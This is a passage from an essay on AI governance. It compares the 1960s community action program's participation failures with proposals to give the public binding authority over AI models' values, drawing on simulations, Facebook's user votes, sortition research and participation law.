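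Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained their models without working closely with the people who invented the training method. Anthropic told policymakers that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design and help fit models to particular communities. On that view, the public mainly contributes information, and the developer decides how to use it.

These are good reasons to have experts review a proposal, but weaker reasons for the company to have the last word on questions that are mainly about values. An engineer may know whether a model can detect that a user is a child, but has no special authority on whether a model should put individual liberty ahead of the common good. OpenAI itself similarly argues that a model's intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values.

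OpenAI also relies on personal choice. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults that a developer or user can change, and the company argues that this saves it from judging morality on everyone's behalf. For matters such as tone, or how directly a model states an opinion, that may work better than any vote. It doesn't help with the rules that users can't change, or help people affected by a model that somebody else is using, such as a tenant whose landlord screens applications with a chatbot.

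## Proposals to give the public binding authority over model values

OpenAI and Anthropic kept final authority when they consulted the public, and several groups of researchers have proposed ways to share that authority. In the most detailed plan, *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark propose a standing committee of developers and citizens to keep revising a model's value document. They also ran a simulation to test how much sabotage the process could withstand.

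### The Danish committee

Beltoft and colleagues focus on "sovereign" models, which a country develops for its own use, with Denmark as their example. A national program has a public mandate that a private company lacks. They argue that without its own constitution, a sovereign model would at best take its norms from the large AI companies.

Under Beltoft and colleagues' plan, any participant could propose a provision (a single statement of value) or challenge one already in the document. A committee would then decide, with some seats held by developers and the rest filled by citizens chosen at random (sortition). Beltoft and colleagues class citizens' proposals as a form of tokenism on Arnstein's ladder, because proposals can reveal a problem but can't settle a conflict over values.

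The committee would start from a draft. Beltoft and colleagues suggest basing Denmark's draft on European and Danish law, professional ethics, and a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked values such as freedom and trust. They concede that whoever designs the procedure will make choices that nobody has authorized, including who gets to take part. San Francisco's officials made such a choice when they drew target areas that left out many of the city's poor families.

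### Settled, contested and underdetermined provisions

Each provision would carry one of three labels:

- Settled: the committee has agreed on a text without serious objections. Most provisions should be settled, including those based on human rights.
- Contested: people still disagree in good faith after deliberating. The committee writes a main version and at least one minority version, records who supported each and why, and gives them equal standing.
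- Underdetermined: the committee deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate in countries with conflicting privacy laws.

Anyone who wants a provision labeled "contested" must show that more information wouldn't settle the disagreement, that a whole group of people shares it, and that it is about values rather than facts. For example, residents of a town that uses a model to plan nursery meals might disagree about whether it should leave out pork by default. If they divide along religious lines and still disagree after discussion, the provision on pork would probably qualify. A dispute about whether menus without pork cost more would not, because someone could check the prices.

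The label addresses a weakness in Anthropic's 2023 vote, whose scoring rule dropped statements that divided participants. Under the Danish plan, a later committee could adopt a minority version, much as a later court can adopt a dissenting judge's opinion. The record would also help an auditor detect capture by showing whether the same group lost every time.

But the model still has to plan the meals. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both views, follow the main version unless a particular town chooses the other, or leave the decision to a person. They would let the people who train and deploy the model choose among these options, so those people could keep a minority version in the document without it ever affecting a reply.

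### How the simulation worked

Beltoft and colleagues built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many imaginary people act according to fixed probabilities. It had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, normally half developers and half randomly drawn citizens. The committee kept the same members for all 100 rounds of a run.

Each provision had a hidden label, either harmful or harmless. In each round, citizens proposed 20 provisions, and 50 citizens reviewed existing ones and could contest them. The committee could handle 20 items per round and admitted a provision if at least half its members voted for it. Honest members judged harm correctly 85 percent of the time, while bad members voted the wrong way 95 percent of the time.

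Some bad citizens pushed harmful text, which made up 90 percent of their proposals. Others flooded the review queue by challenging every provision they reviewed. The researchers tested 21 proportions of bad citizens, from none to all, and ran each setting 30 times. A run passed if at least 90 percent of the provisions in the final document were harmless. They counted the process as robust at a given proportion if at least 95 percent of runs passed, which meant at least 29 of the 30 runs.

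By this standard, the process withstood up to 55 percent bad citizens when they pushed harmful text, 80 percent when they flooded the queue, and 65 percent when they divided between the two tactics. With 60 percent pushing harmful text, the median document was still 98 percent harmless, but more than a quarter of the runs failed. The random draw of committee members probably explains much of this difference between runs, since a committee with too many bad citizens stayed in office for the whole run.

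The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test counted only harm in the text the committee admitted. A document with a single harmless provision would pass even if every other proposal was still in the queue. Averaged over all levels of flooding, only 40 percent of harmless proposals got into the document, and the committee granted fewer than half of the genuine claims of disagreement.

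### Why the result depends on honest developers

The process could survive a majority of bad citizens because Beltoft and colleagues assumed that no developers were bad. If 55 percent of citizens are bad and developers hold half of the committee's 50 seats, only about 14 members are bad.

The voting rules show how much this assumption matters. An honest member votes for harmful text 15 percent of the time and a bad member 95 percent of the time, so

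expected votes for harmful text = 0.15 × honest members + 0.95 × bad members.

Harmful text needs 25 votes to be admitted, so it has roughly an even chance once 21 or 22 members are bad. The table applies the same reasoning to different committees, assuming every citizen is bad. The last column gives the median score that Beltoft and colleagues found when at least three-quarters of citizens were bad and used both attacks. A score of 1.00 means all the admitted text was harmless.

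| Seats held by developers | Expected votes for harmful text | Expected votes for harmless text | Median score in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| A quarter | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0.00 |
| Half | 27.5 | 22.5 | 0.58 |
| Three-quarters | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.00 |
| All | 7.5 | 42.5 | 1.00 |

In the simulation, developers with a quarter of the seats couldn't stop harmful text, and bad citizens could also vote down harmless text. With three-quarters of the seats, developers could outvote the citizens no matter how many were bad, and the committee scored 1.00, but so did a committee with no citizens. The simulation can't show whether public participation improves a value document, because it measures only how well a committee resists bad citizens, and its honest citizens know nothing that developers don't.

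Twenty-five bad developers would do as much damage as 25 bad citizens, and bad developers with three-quarters of the seats could pass harmful text even if every citizen were honest. Beltoft and colleagues gave their simulation a setting for bad developers but left it at zero. This matters even if developers aren't malicious, because a developer funded by its national government might prefer a model that is lenient toward that government.

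Other assumptions separate the simulation from a real committee. Members made their mistakes independently, so errors tended to cancel out, whereas engineers from one laboratory may share a blind spot. Bad citizens did not coordinate. Nobody could win over a member by offering a job, as the mayor's allies did in Philadelphia. Each provision was either harmful or harmless, though people often argue about values because they disagree about what counts as harm. The simulated citizens didn't belong to groups with different interests, so the results can't show whether a minority would keep losing. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the probabilities they chose.

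### A backlog without sabotage

The committee fell behind even when every citizen was honest. The queue averaged 465 items, and only 77 percent of harmless proposals had made it into the document. Citizens submitted 20 proposals per round, which was all the committee could handle, so every challenge to an existing provision lengthened the queue.

Beltoft and colleagues treat the workload as a planning problem, and a committee that met more often could handle more proposals. But a real committee would receive far more of them. If 2 percent of Denmark's roughly six million people each made a proposal, there would be about 120,000. Someone would first have to merge or discard most of these, as the Collective Intelligence Project did in Anthropic's vote, and that person would have considerable power over the result.

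On paper, the plan would give citizens a real share of the decision. If they held half the seats, they would be on the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder. Under the simulation's voting rule, 25 citizens voting together could pass a provision that every developer opposed, and the developers could do the same to them. But Beltoft and colleagues don't specify a law or contract that would require anyone to train the model on the committee's text, so the committee would have binding authority only if the Danish state gave it some. They also worry that a committee might ignore other citizens' proposals, and say they can only urge developers to take those contributions seriously. They use Arnstein's ladder but don't discuss the community action boards that she was partly writing about, where a sponsor's power to withdraw money often mattered more than the number of seats.

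### Collective control through voting theory

A value document covers only part of what developers decide. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for decisions throughout a model's development over which the public could share control. These include whether to build a system, what data to train it on, what goals and values to give it, whether it is ready for release, and what sources it consults after release. They analyze these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

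The strongest proposed power is to stop a system's release. The people the system affects would set tests in advance, and the developer could deploy the finished system only if it passed. If people disagree about how strict a test should be, the median of their answers is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose five people want maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. The median and the average are both 3. If the last person asks for 50 instead, the median stays at 3, but the average rises to 12.

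Bachmann and colleagues treat choosing a constitution as a multi-winner election in which the candidates are values. The voting rule can greatly affect which values win. Suppose 60 people support one set of ten values, 40 people support a different ten, and the constitution has room for ten. If the values with the most supporters win, the larger group gets all ten. Under a proportional rule, the larger group gets six and the smaller group gets four. Anthropic's 2023 rule, which multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, would give every value a score of zero.

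The proportional rule seems fairest, but it could produce a constitution whose values contradict one another. Members of a parliament elected proportionally also disagree, but they can negotiate after the election. With contradictory values in a constitution, somebody would instead have to tell the model how to weigh them, or leave that to the model.

Social choice theory can also help people check whether a developer has listened. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers with and without the preferences people gave it. If those people like the answers better when the system ignores their preferences, something has gone wrong. An outside auditor could run this test without trusting the developer's account of the consultation.

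None of this transfers authority by itself. Bachmann and colleagues deliberately propose no particular institution, and in their formal model, the company that controls the system still decides how it works. They also leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should get. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could settle the weights, but someone would have to choose the council. They don't discuss the 1960s programs, which are a useful warning on this point. A voting rule requires a list of voters, and in Harlem and San Francisco, people were fighting over who spoke for the neighborhood.

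### The Right to AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that everyone affected by AI has a "Right to AI," meaning a right to help shape and govern it. They adapt the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should share in shaping their cities. They describe four tiers:

1. Consumer-based: people use AI services and can fill in a survey or feedback form.
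2. Private organization-led: companies take in some public feedback but keep most decisions.
3. Government-controlled: agencies set the rules and may consult the public.
4. Citizen-controlled: citizens govern training data, oversee deployment through assemblies, and define a model's goals and ethical limits.

The top tier would transfer more authority than the Danish committee. But the tiers are less precise than Arnstein's rungs, because they are based partly on who is in charge rather than on how much power the public has. A government that wrote a model's values in secret could leave the public with less power than a company that gave an outside board a binding vote.

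In practice, Mushkani and colleagues recommend something more modest than the top tier. Cities, civic groups and companies would set up local AI councils as advisers, and these "may gain decision-making authority" over time. They don't explain why anyone would hand over that authority. In the 1960s, the poor got a guaranteed share of seats on community action boards only when Congress changed the law.

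Of the nine projects reviewed, the Māori Data Sovereignty Initiative seems to come closest to binding authority. Māori communities set rules for sharing their language data, so they can withhold it from a developer who ignores them. But their control is limited, because a developer with enough data from elsewhere could go ahead without them.

Mushkani and colleagues rely on Arnstein for their theory of participation, but their main historical example is not community action but Jane Jacobs, the writer who fought highway plans in New York. Jacobs put pressure on officials from outside, so her campaign is better evidence for organizing than for giving residents seats on a council. They also leave open who would pay for participation, although many community action agencies depended on funding decisions every year.

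### Reviving maximum feasible participation

*Democratizing AI in public administration* (Taylor et al., 2025) takes its central idea from the 1964 Act. It proposes reviving "maximum feasible participation" and adapting it to the AI that government agencies use. Taylor and colleagues regard the principle as a historical framework for social justice and hope it can make these systems fairer to vulnerable people.

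This aim is narrower than public control of a general-purpose model, and probably easier to achieve. A welfare office knows which families its software will score, so it has a fairly clear list of people to invite, and a legislature can require it to invite them. Nobody has such a list for a chatbot with users all over the world.

But the phrase doesn't specify how much authority the public would get, and it didn't in the 1960s either. If a legislature copied the wording into a law on AI, a welfare office could hold a few meetings about its software and plausibly claim to have complied. The vagueness did help Native American tribes, because they already had governments that could act on their own reading of the phrase. Most people scored by a welfare office's software have no organization that could do the same for them.

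*A People's AI* (2026) makes a broader case for local control. It argues that keeping a human involved in an AI system does little for grassroots democracy, and calls for communities to ground AI development in their own needs and knowledge. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 brief by the law professor Michele Gilman, counts decision-making power as part of participation and notes that public input can lead to unwanted projects being rejected. A right to reject a system is easier to define than a right to take part as far as feasible, because anyone can see whether a welfare office installed software that residents had voted against.

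## Which failures would recur if communities set model values

Community action went wrong in five main ways: its mandate was undefined, few people took part, organized groups or officials took control of some boards, existing authorities fought back, and sponsors withdrew the power they had given. Whether each failure would recur depends on whether its causes are present when a community has formal authority over a model's values.

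| Failure | What produced it in the 1960s | Does that hold for AI? | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined mandate | Congress passed a phrase that its supporters read differently | For a law, yes. A company can write exact rules | Uncertain |
| Low participation | Residents voted for unpaid boards with little visible power | Yes, and probably more so | Likely |
| Capture | Few people took part, and others controlled staff and money | Yes, though a lottery weakens the first cause | Likely in an open vote, uncertain with a lottery |
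| Backlash | Boards opposed officials who had influence over the sponsor | Yes, if many people share the model | Likely for a widely used model, uncertain for a local one |
| Withdrawal | The sponsor could let a grant run out | Yes, and the public may not notice | Likely without a legal duty |

### An undefined mandate

The planners of community action had three different ideas of what an agency was for, and Congress passed the bill without choosing among them. A law on AI could easily pass the same way, because legislators who want the public to advise and legislators who want it to have a veto can both vote for "meaningful participation."

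A company has less need to be vague, because it doesn't have to assemble a majority. When Facebook let users vote on its policies, the rule it set had faults, but it was clear. The result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of users voted, and would otherwise be advisory.

Scope is harder to define than voting rules. In *Participation and Power*, an article on federal agencies, Rahman distinguishes between giving people input and giving them a share of the decision. A board might share in decisions about a value document but have no power over the training data, the graders or the weight each principle gets. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment had no vote on such choices.

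It is also unclear who the members are. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that each group's preferences may need a different weight at each stage of development. That seems fair, but at every stage people could reopen the argument about who counts. A careful sponsor could avoid an undefined mandate, so I think it is uncertain, rather than likely, that this failure would recur.

### Low participation

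In Philadelphia's first poverty election, 2.6 percent of eligible residents voted. Two Facebook votes are probably the closest equivalent to a public vote on a model's values, because they asked users to judge long policy documents that applied to everyone.

In 2009 Facebook users chose between the site's old and new policies. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) put turnout at 0.32 percent of roughly 200 million users, or about 640,000 people. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports that 668,872 of more than a billion users voted in December 2012, or under 0.07 percent. The number of users had grown fivefold while the number of voters had barely changed. Philadelphia's turnout was about eight times Facebook's in 2009 and nearly forty times Facebook's in 2012.

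Facebook's rules may have kept people away. The Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote*, written during one of the company's votes, called the process a farce because only users who had "liked" the site's governance page would be notified. That was about 2 million people, or 0.2 percent of users, and the vote would bind the company only if 30 percent took part. But Schrage, a Facebook vice president, said that in December 2012 the company had also notified users by email and in their news feeds, and turnout was still tiny. People have little reason to read two policy documents before voting if they expect turnout to fall short of the threshold.

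A sponsor can avoid low election turnout by recruiting a panel, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but then low participation takes the form of refused invitations. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at 343 citizens' assemblies and similar bodies that reported how many of the people they contacted agreed to take part. The median acceptance rate was 4 percent, and nine out of ten bodies had rates below 11 percent. These figures are only roughly comparable because organizers count acceptance differently. A British assembly on Brexit, for example, could have reported either 55 or 23 percent, depending on the method. Low acceptance matters because people who refuse may differ from those who accept in ways that affect the outcome, and a larger panel wouldn't correct for that.

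AI might reduce the effort of taking part. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview a person and argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. They had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion themselves, by sending an agent, and by giving their views to a single model that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves. But sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and an agent could attend far more discussions than a person.

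But some agents had more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent moved the group's budget closer to the preference of the person it represented if it had instructions to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude also had more influence than those running on any of the other four models. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, would therefore have an advantage. People would still have to care enough to sign up, and most Philadelphians and nearly all Facebook users did not.

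### Capture, and what 1,301 people could do

When turnout is low, a small organized group can take control of a board. Suppose a city has 100,000 eligible people and the same turnout as Philadelphia's first election, so 2,600 people vote. If the whole city elects a board of 50, and each voter can vote for 50 candidates, a group of 1,301 is a majority and can fill every seat. That group is 1.3 percent of the eligible population.

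Now suppose the city fills the 50 seats by lottery. The group can expect

seats = 50 × group members in the pool ÷ everyone in the pool,

where the pool is everyone willing to serve. If all 100,000 people are willing, the group gets 50 × 1,301 ÷ 100,000, or 0.65 seats on average, and it has about an even chance of getting none.

In practice, most people decline the invitation. If all 1,301 members of the group accept but only 5 percent of the other 98,699 people do, the pool shrinks to about 6,236 people. The group makes up 21 percent of that pool and can expect about 10 seats. The result is the same on average if the city invites only a random sample, because sampling reduces the number of acceptances from the group and from everyone else in proportion.

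| Acceptance rate among everyone else | Seats the group can expect, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.65 |
| 44 percent, as in an assembly in Georgia | 1.5 |
| 10 percent | 5.8 |
| 5 percent | 10.4 |
| 4 percent, the median in Spada and Peixoto's data | 12.4 |

The assumption that every organized person accepts is extreme, but organized people are likely to accept more often than others. *Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues) notes that people who serve on such panels tend to be more engaged with politics than average. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives college graduates as an example of a group that accepts more often than others.

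Even so, the lottery is much harder to capture than the election. To expect half the seats at a 5 percent acceptance rate, the group would need about 4,760 members instead of 1,301. But ten coordinated members on a board of 50 would still win any vote in which 16 of the other 40 agreed with them.

Organizers usually also set quotas so that the panel matches the population by traits such as age, sex and education. Quotas correct for some of the bias in who volunteers, but they give people a reason to lie. If few volunteers are, say, young men without a college degree, anyone who claims to be one has a better chance of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that under one common selection method, a volunteer who guesses the right traits to claim can be certain of selection. They designed a method that limits the gain from lying.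 If *c* people in a pool of *n* are willing to lie, and no combination of traits is too rare in the pool, no liar's chance rises by more than roughly √*c* ÷ *n*. Quadrupling the number of liars therefore only doubles this limit, and doubling the pool halves it. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, get similar protection by drawing at random from all the panels that meet the quotas. Neither method helps if a group's members tell the truth about themselves but accept invitations more often than other people do.

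All of this assumes that the participants are real people. Poll workers in Philadelphia could at least see who came in, but a sponsor can recruit participants to set a model's values from anywhere, and some of them may be software. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. The tests for AI flagged 2.4 percent of the people surveyed in person and between 6 and 41 percent of the online respondents, though some of the latter may have been humans who pasted in answers. Most of the fakes probably had no political purpose. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe the people behind them as survey-takers trying to earn a few dollars.

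Zhang and colleagues also had an expert who knew their tests build an agent to beat them, and the tests never detected it. They found this less worrying than it sounds, because the agent cost $6.23 per survey and a participant earned $1. That would deter someone who wants the money, but less so someone who wants to decide how a popular model talks about abortion or a war. At $6.23 each, 1,301 fake voters would cost about $8,100, plus whatever it took to get them past the sponsor's identity checks. A company with users all over the world has no list of residents to check names against, as a city does.

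A campaign can also get past identity checks by using real people. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes operations that write messages with AI and have volunteers post them under their own names, so that one organizer's messages look like the views of many people.

A developer seems unlikely to capture a board by winning over its members with jobs, as Philadelphia's leaders did, because a board that edits a value document would have few jobs to offer. But like Mayor Tate, a developer would control the staff, who would explain the technical choices to the board and tell it what was feasible. Choosing members by lottery protects a board from organized outsiders, but it may make members more dependent on the staff, because people chosen at random know less about the subject than people who sought a seat.

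### Who the mayors would be

Mayors objected to community action because it paid people to challenge decisions that voters had elected the mayors to make. A board with binding authority over a model's values would have to deal with at least four counterparts to those mayors.

Legislatures have the most direct claim to settle contested questions for everyone, since voters chose them to do so. They can also pass laws that overrule a local body. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have responded to public resistance to AI projects by moving to preempt local review.

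Regulators and other executive agencies may want a model to do something that its value document forbids, and they may punish the developer for refusing. For example, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded that it be available for every lawful use. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

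The case shows that a government may fight hard over a few lines about what a model will do. It isn't an example of backlash against participation, because no community had set those limits. But a public board that had written the same lines would have faced the same opponent and would probably have had less money for lawyers.

Developers are a more awkward counterpart because they would also be the sponsor. A developer that disliked a board's decision could cut off the board itself, whereas Syracuse's mayor had to persuade OEO to cut off the training center. Developers would also have practical reasons to resist. Rahman points out that a veto is most disruptive at the end of a process, when months or years of work are at stake, and that this tempts officials to turn consultation into a formality. A developer would face the same temptation if its board first saw a model just before release.

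Finally, communities that did not take part could object. People in Ohio who disliked what Newark's agency did could complain to Congress, but the agency had no power over them. If a board elsewhere set the values of a model that they used, its decisions would affect them directly, so they would have a better reason to object than they had in Newark's case.

Most community action agencies got along with their local officials, but I expect a backlash against a board with binding authority over a widely used model. An agency's decisions usually affected only its own area, so a fight over one agency didn't spread to the others, at least until Congress got involved. A shared model would have only one board, so every authority that disliked any of its decisions would have the same target. A town that sets values for its own library's chatbot may never face such a backlash.

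### Withdrawal by the sponsor

OEO ended CDGM's control of its preschools in Mississippi by letting a grant run out. Facebook ended user voting almost as quietly. The changes on its December 2012 ballot included a plan to abolish voting, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). Of those who voted, 88 percent (589,141 people) wanted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was below the 30 percent needed to make the result binding, and the company adopted the changes the next day.

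Turnout in 2009 had also been far below 30 percent, but Facebook waived the rule and accepted the result, with about three-quarters of voters choosing the new documents. Two votes are too few to prove a motive, but a sponsor gives up very little power if it can waive a threshold when it likes the result and enforce it when it doesn't.

Government agencies can similarly withdraw participation when only their own policies require it. Rahman reports that the second Trump administration rescinded several agencies' policies, some of them decades old, of taking public comments on proposed rules. Participation that Congress has written into law is harder to withdraw, as Nixon found in 1973.

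Withdrawal could be harder to see with AI than it was in Mississippi, where parents knew at once that a preschool had closed. A developer can retrain a model without telling anyone. It could give a community's document less weight in training, or change the instructions to the graders, while the board went on meeting and the text stayed unchanged on the website. Users might notice that the model answered some questions differently, but they would find it hard to tell a broken promise from an ordinary update. The original failure happened because the sponsor was free to withdraw, and it seems likely to recur wherever no law or contract limits a developer's freedom to do the same.

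### One model, many communities

Community action agencies mostly spent money in their own areas. If the Western Addition turned down a tutoring program, children in Chinatown could still have one. A model's values are different, because the same model may serve communities that want opposite things from it.

Giving each community its own version of a model would remove a lot of conflict, perhaps most of it, since many disagreements about a model's behavior concern tone, topics and local custom. Suppose two towns each set the values of a tutoring model. One town wants it to answer teenagers' questions about contraception, and the other wants it to refer teenagers to their parents. With separate versions, both towns get what they want, and neither has to outvote the other.

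But suppose the second town also wants the model to tell teenagers that contraception never works. The developer would presumably refuse, because the claim is false and could hurt someone. That refusal is a limit on every version of the model, and somebody has to decide what such limits are. Beltoft and colleagues would treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. In *The Right to AI* (2025), Mushkani and colleagues suggest combining local autonomy with standardized guidelines. Both ideas are sensible, but neither removes the argument over what the shared limits should be, and a community that loses that argument has to accept the result even in its own version.

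In the South, the 1960s program faced the problem of who gets to define the community. The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) let communities choose their own activities but did not let them segregate. If it had simply deferred to each community, officials like Alabama's Governor Wallace would have decided who belonged to it.

Separate versions also leave out people who disagree with the rest of their town and people elsewhere who are affected by its version. A landlords' association could set the values of a model that screens tenants, and the tenants would have no say. Small electorates are also easier to capture. In a town with 5,000 eligible people and 2.6 percent turnout, 130 people vote, so 66 can decide the result.

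### The objection that companies are not governments

A critic could accept all of this and still think the comparison is a mistake. The war on poverty spent taxpayers' money, and citizens have a right to a say in what their government does. An AI developer sells a product to customers who can switch to another one, and the developer's owners never agreed to share control with the public.

This objection combines two claims. The first is that the public has no right to authority over a company's model. The history of community action can't settle that, because Congress chose to share its authority, and that choice doesn't oblige a company to do the same. The second is that people who dislike a model can switch to another. This is a weaker answer for people who aren't the customer, such as a tenant whose landlord uses the model, because they can't cancel the subscription.

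Facebook is the best evidence against the other claim, that the program's failures have no bearing on companies. It was a private company whose users could leave, but turnout in its votes was still very low, and it took the vote away within four years. Neither failure depended on the sponsor being a government. People skip votes that seem unlikely to change anything, and a sponsor that can end an arrangement may do so when it becomes inconvenient. Most community action agencies were private corporations themselves, and that did not protect them from either problem.

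The critic is right about some important differences, but they mostly make things harder for the public. Voters could remove a mayor who took over an agency, and courts could enforce the law that created it, but users have no vote on who runs an AI company. Competition is a more difficult case, because OEO had no rival that could win over its clients by ignoring the poor. A developer that accepted a board's limits might lose customers to one that didn't, and the board would then control the values of a model that fewer people used. The community action record doesn't show how a board should respond to that.

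## Which safeguards the record supports

Planners could have removed the causes of several of community action's failures, though doing so would usually have had drawbacks. The table grades the evidence for nine possible safeguards. Evidence is direct only if someone in the program used the safeguard and we know roughly what followed. It is indirect if it comes from another field or from harm done where the safeguard was missing.

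| Safeguard | Case it might have changed | Main cost | Evidence | Tried in community action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written list of what the board decides | San Francisco | Rigidity | Indirect | On paper |
| Published rule for who counts as affected | San Francisco | Any rule leaves someone out | Direct, with mixed results | Yes |
| Pay and independent technical help | Philadelphia | Money | Indirect | Partly |
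| Selection by lot | San Francisco | Members with no organization behind them | Indirect | No |
| Seats for existing authorities | Syracuse | Residents' power | Direct | Yes |
| Funding fixed for several years | Mississippi | Money tied up in a bad board | Indirect | No |
| Outside audit | Harlem | Fees and delay | Indirect | Partly |
| Recorded dissent | Philadelphia | Very little | Indirect | On paper |
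| Appeal against the sponsor | Mississippi | Delay | Direct | Yes, in court |

The agencies in these cases never tried selection by lot or funding fixed for several years. They also had no appeals body, apart from the courts, that could overrule OEO. There is no evidence on how any of the nine safeguards would work on a public board with binding authority over an AI model's values, because no major developer seems to have created such a board.

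### Gilman's review of participation laws

The broadest evidence comes from other laws that require public participation. In a Data & Society brief, the law professor Michele Gilman reviewed such mandates in antipoverty programs, land use and environmental law to draw lessons for AI. She found that participation was most likely to matter when a law required it and officials worked openly and respected what residents knew. Where residents had no real power over the result, consultation left them more distrustful.

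Gilman's main model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects, with public input, before they approve it. She cites a National Academies review that found participation was associated with better decisions on average. That doesn't prove that participation caused the improvement, since well-run agencies may also consult people more. Her claim that participation prevents harm "when done right" is hard to disprove.

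One of her examples closely resembles the 1964 Act. Federal law required states to seek "stakeholder input" when they adopted apps that track home care workers, but didn't define the term, and states left out labor and disability advocates. Nancy Morrell, who is paid to care for her disabled sister, couldn't get into her state's app for several weeks, and her paychecks came late.

Gilman makes eight recommendations for AI:

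1. Involve the public at every stage, beginning with whether to use AI at all.
2. Remove practical barriers, such as inconvenient meeting times and the cost of child care.
3. Give communities technical training and support, and treat their own knowledge as expertise.
4. Budget for participation and commit to acting on the results.
5. Tell people which decisions they can change.
6. Choose methods that suit the people affected, combining small intensive groups with ways to reach many more.
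7. Measure the results, using standards the public helped to set.
8. Require participation by law, with a way to enforce it.

The last recommendation best fits the history of community action, because a statute protected the agencies that survived the Nixon administration. But Congress can weaken a statute. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn’t Exist Anymore* argues that public engagement under NEPA now depends largely on federal agencies' discretion and their fear of lawsuits, so it will vary from one administration to the next.

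### A written mandate

In July 1965 San Francisco's mayor gave the poor a majority on the Executive Committee, then moved its decisions to a council he controlled. A written list of the committee's powers would have made the move an obvious breach. Residents would still have needed someone to enforce the list, but they could have cited a broken rule instead of arguing about what the mayor had meant.

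OEO's *Participation of the Poor in the Planning, Conduct and Evaluation* (1968) later listed seven matters in which the poor should "play major roles," including priorities, budgets and hiring. But an agency could give residents a major role in the budget and still ignore their votes on it.

A better mandate would specify what Rahman and Simonson (2020), in *The Institutional Design of Community Control*, look for in any local body: whether it has power or only input, whether its members are independent, and whether it acts early enough to affect how resources are distributed. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* that federal agencies usually ask for comments after they have drafted a rule, when it is often too late to change much. A board that first sees a value document after the developer has trained a model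 on it would have the same problem. Its mandate should therefore say that it approves the text before training, and whether it also has a say in the graders' instructions.

The drawback of a precise list is rigidity. Tribal councils benefited from the Act's vagueness, and a list drawn up in Washington in 1964 might have excluded a school that taught in Navajo. A list of decisions about AI could also go out of date quickly, so it would need a fixed date for review.

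### Who counts as affected

Community action programs had many membership rules, and they didn't always work as intended. San Francisco drew target areas that left out 39 percent of the city's poor families. Philadelphia's income limit kept seats for the poor, but it also helped make representatives easier to win over with jobs. Publishing a rule in advance lets people challenge it before anyone takes a seat, but it doesn't make the rule good.

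A rule about which residents could vote would not have settled the dispute in Harlem, where Powell and Clark were fighting over control of the agency.

Under the current law on community action, members who represent low-income people on a city-run agency's board must live in the neighborhood served and be able to take an active part, but they don't have to be poor (Justia's *2007 US Code*, 2007). This avoids Philadelphia's problem, though it lets a better-off resident speak for poorer neighbors.

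Residence is little help in deciding who should have a say over a model used worldwide. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, by Kaminski and Malgieri, describes privacy and AI law as moving from a focus on individuals toward participation by the groups a system affects. Such participation is the right starting point for a case like Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, which Gilman describes. In 2019 the landlord planned to replace the tenants' keys with facial recognition. The tenants weren't the technology company's customers, but they would have had to show their faces to get home. They protested and filed a legal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

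A rule for a value document could therefore reserve some seats for people whom others use the model to judge, such as tenants, job applicants and patients. The rule would have to name these groups, and any group it left out would have good reason to complain. A right to petition for a seat, which Congress added to community action in 1966, would at least let those groups contest their exclusion.

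### Pay and independent advice

Philadelphia's council members were unpaid and depended on the mayor's allies for information. By 1968 OEO was telling agencies to cover representatives' transportation and babysitting, pay them an allowance, and send them agendas five days before each meeting. Agencies could also fund neighborhood organizations to hire their own lawyers and planners. A Philadelphia council with its own planner could have found out whether federal rules prevented a project or the staff just didn't want it.

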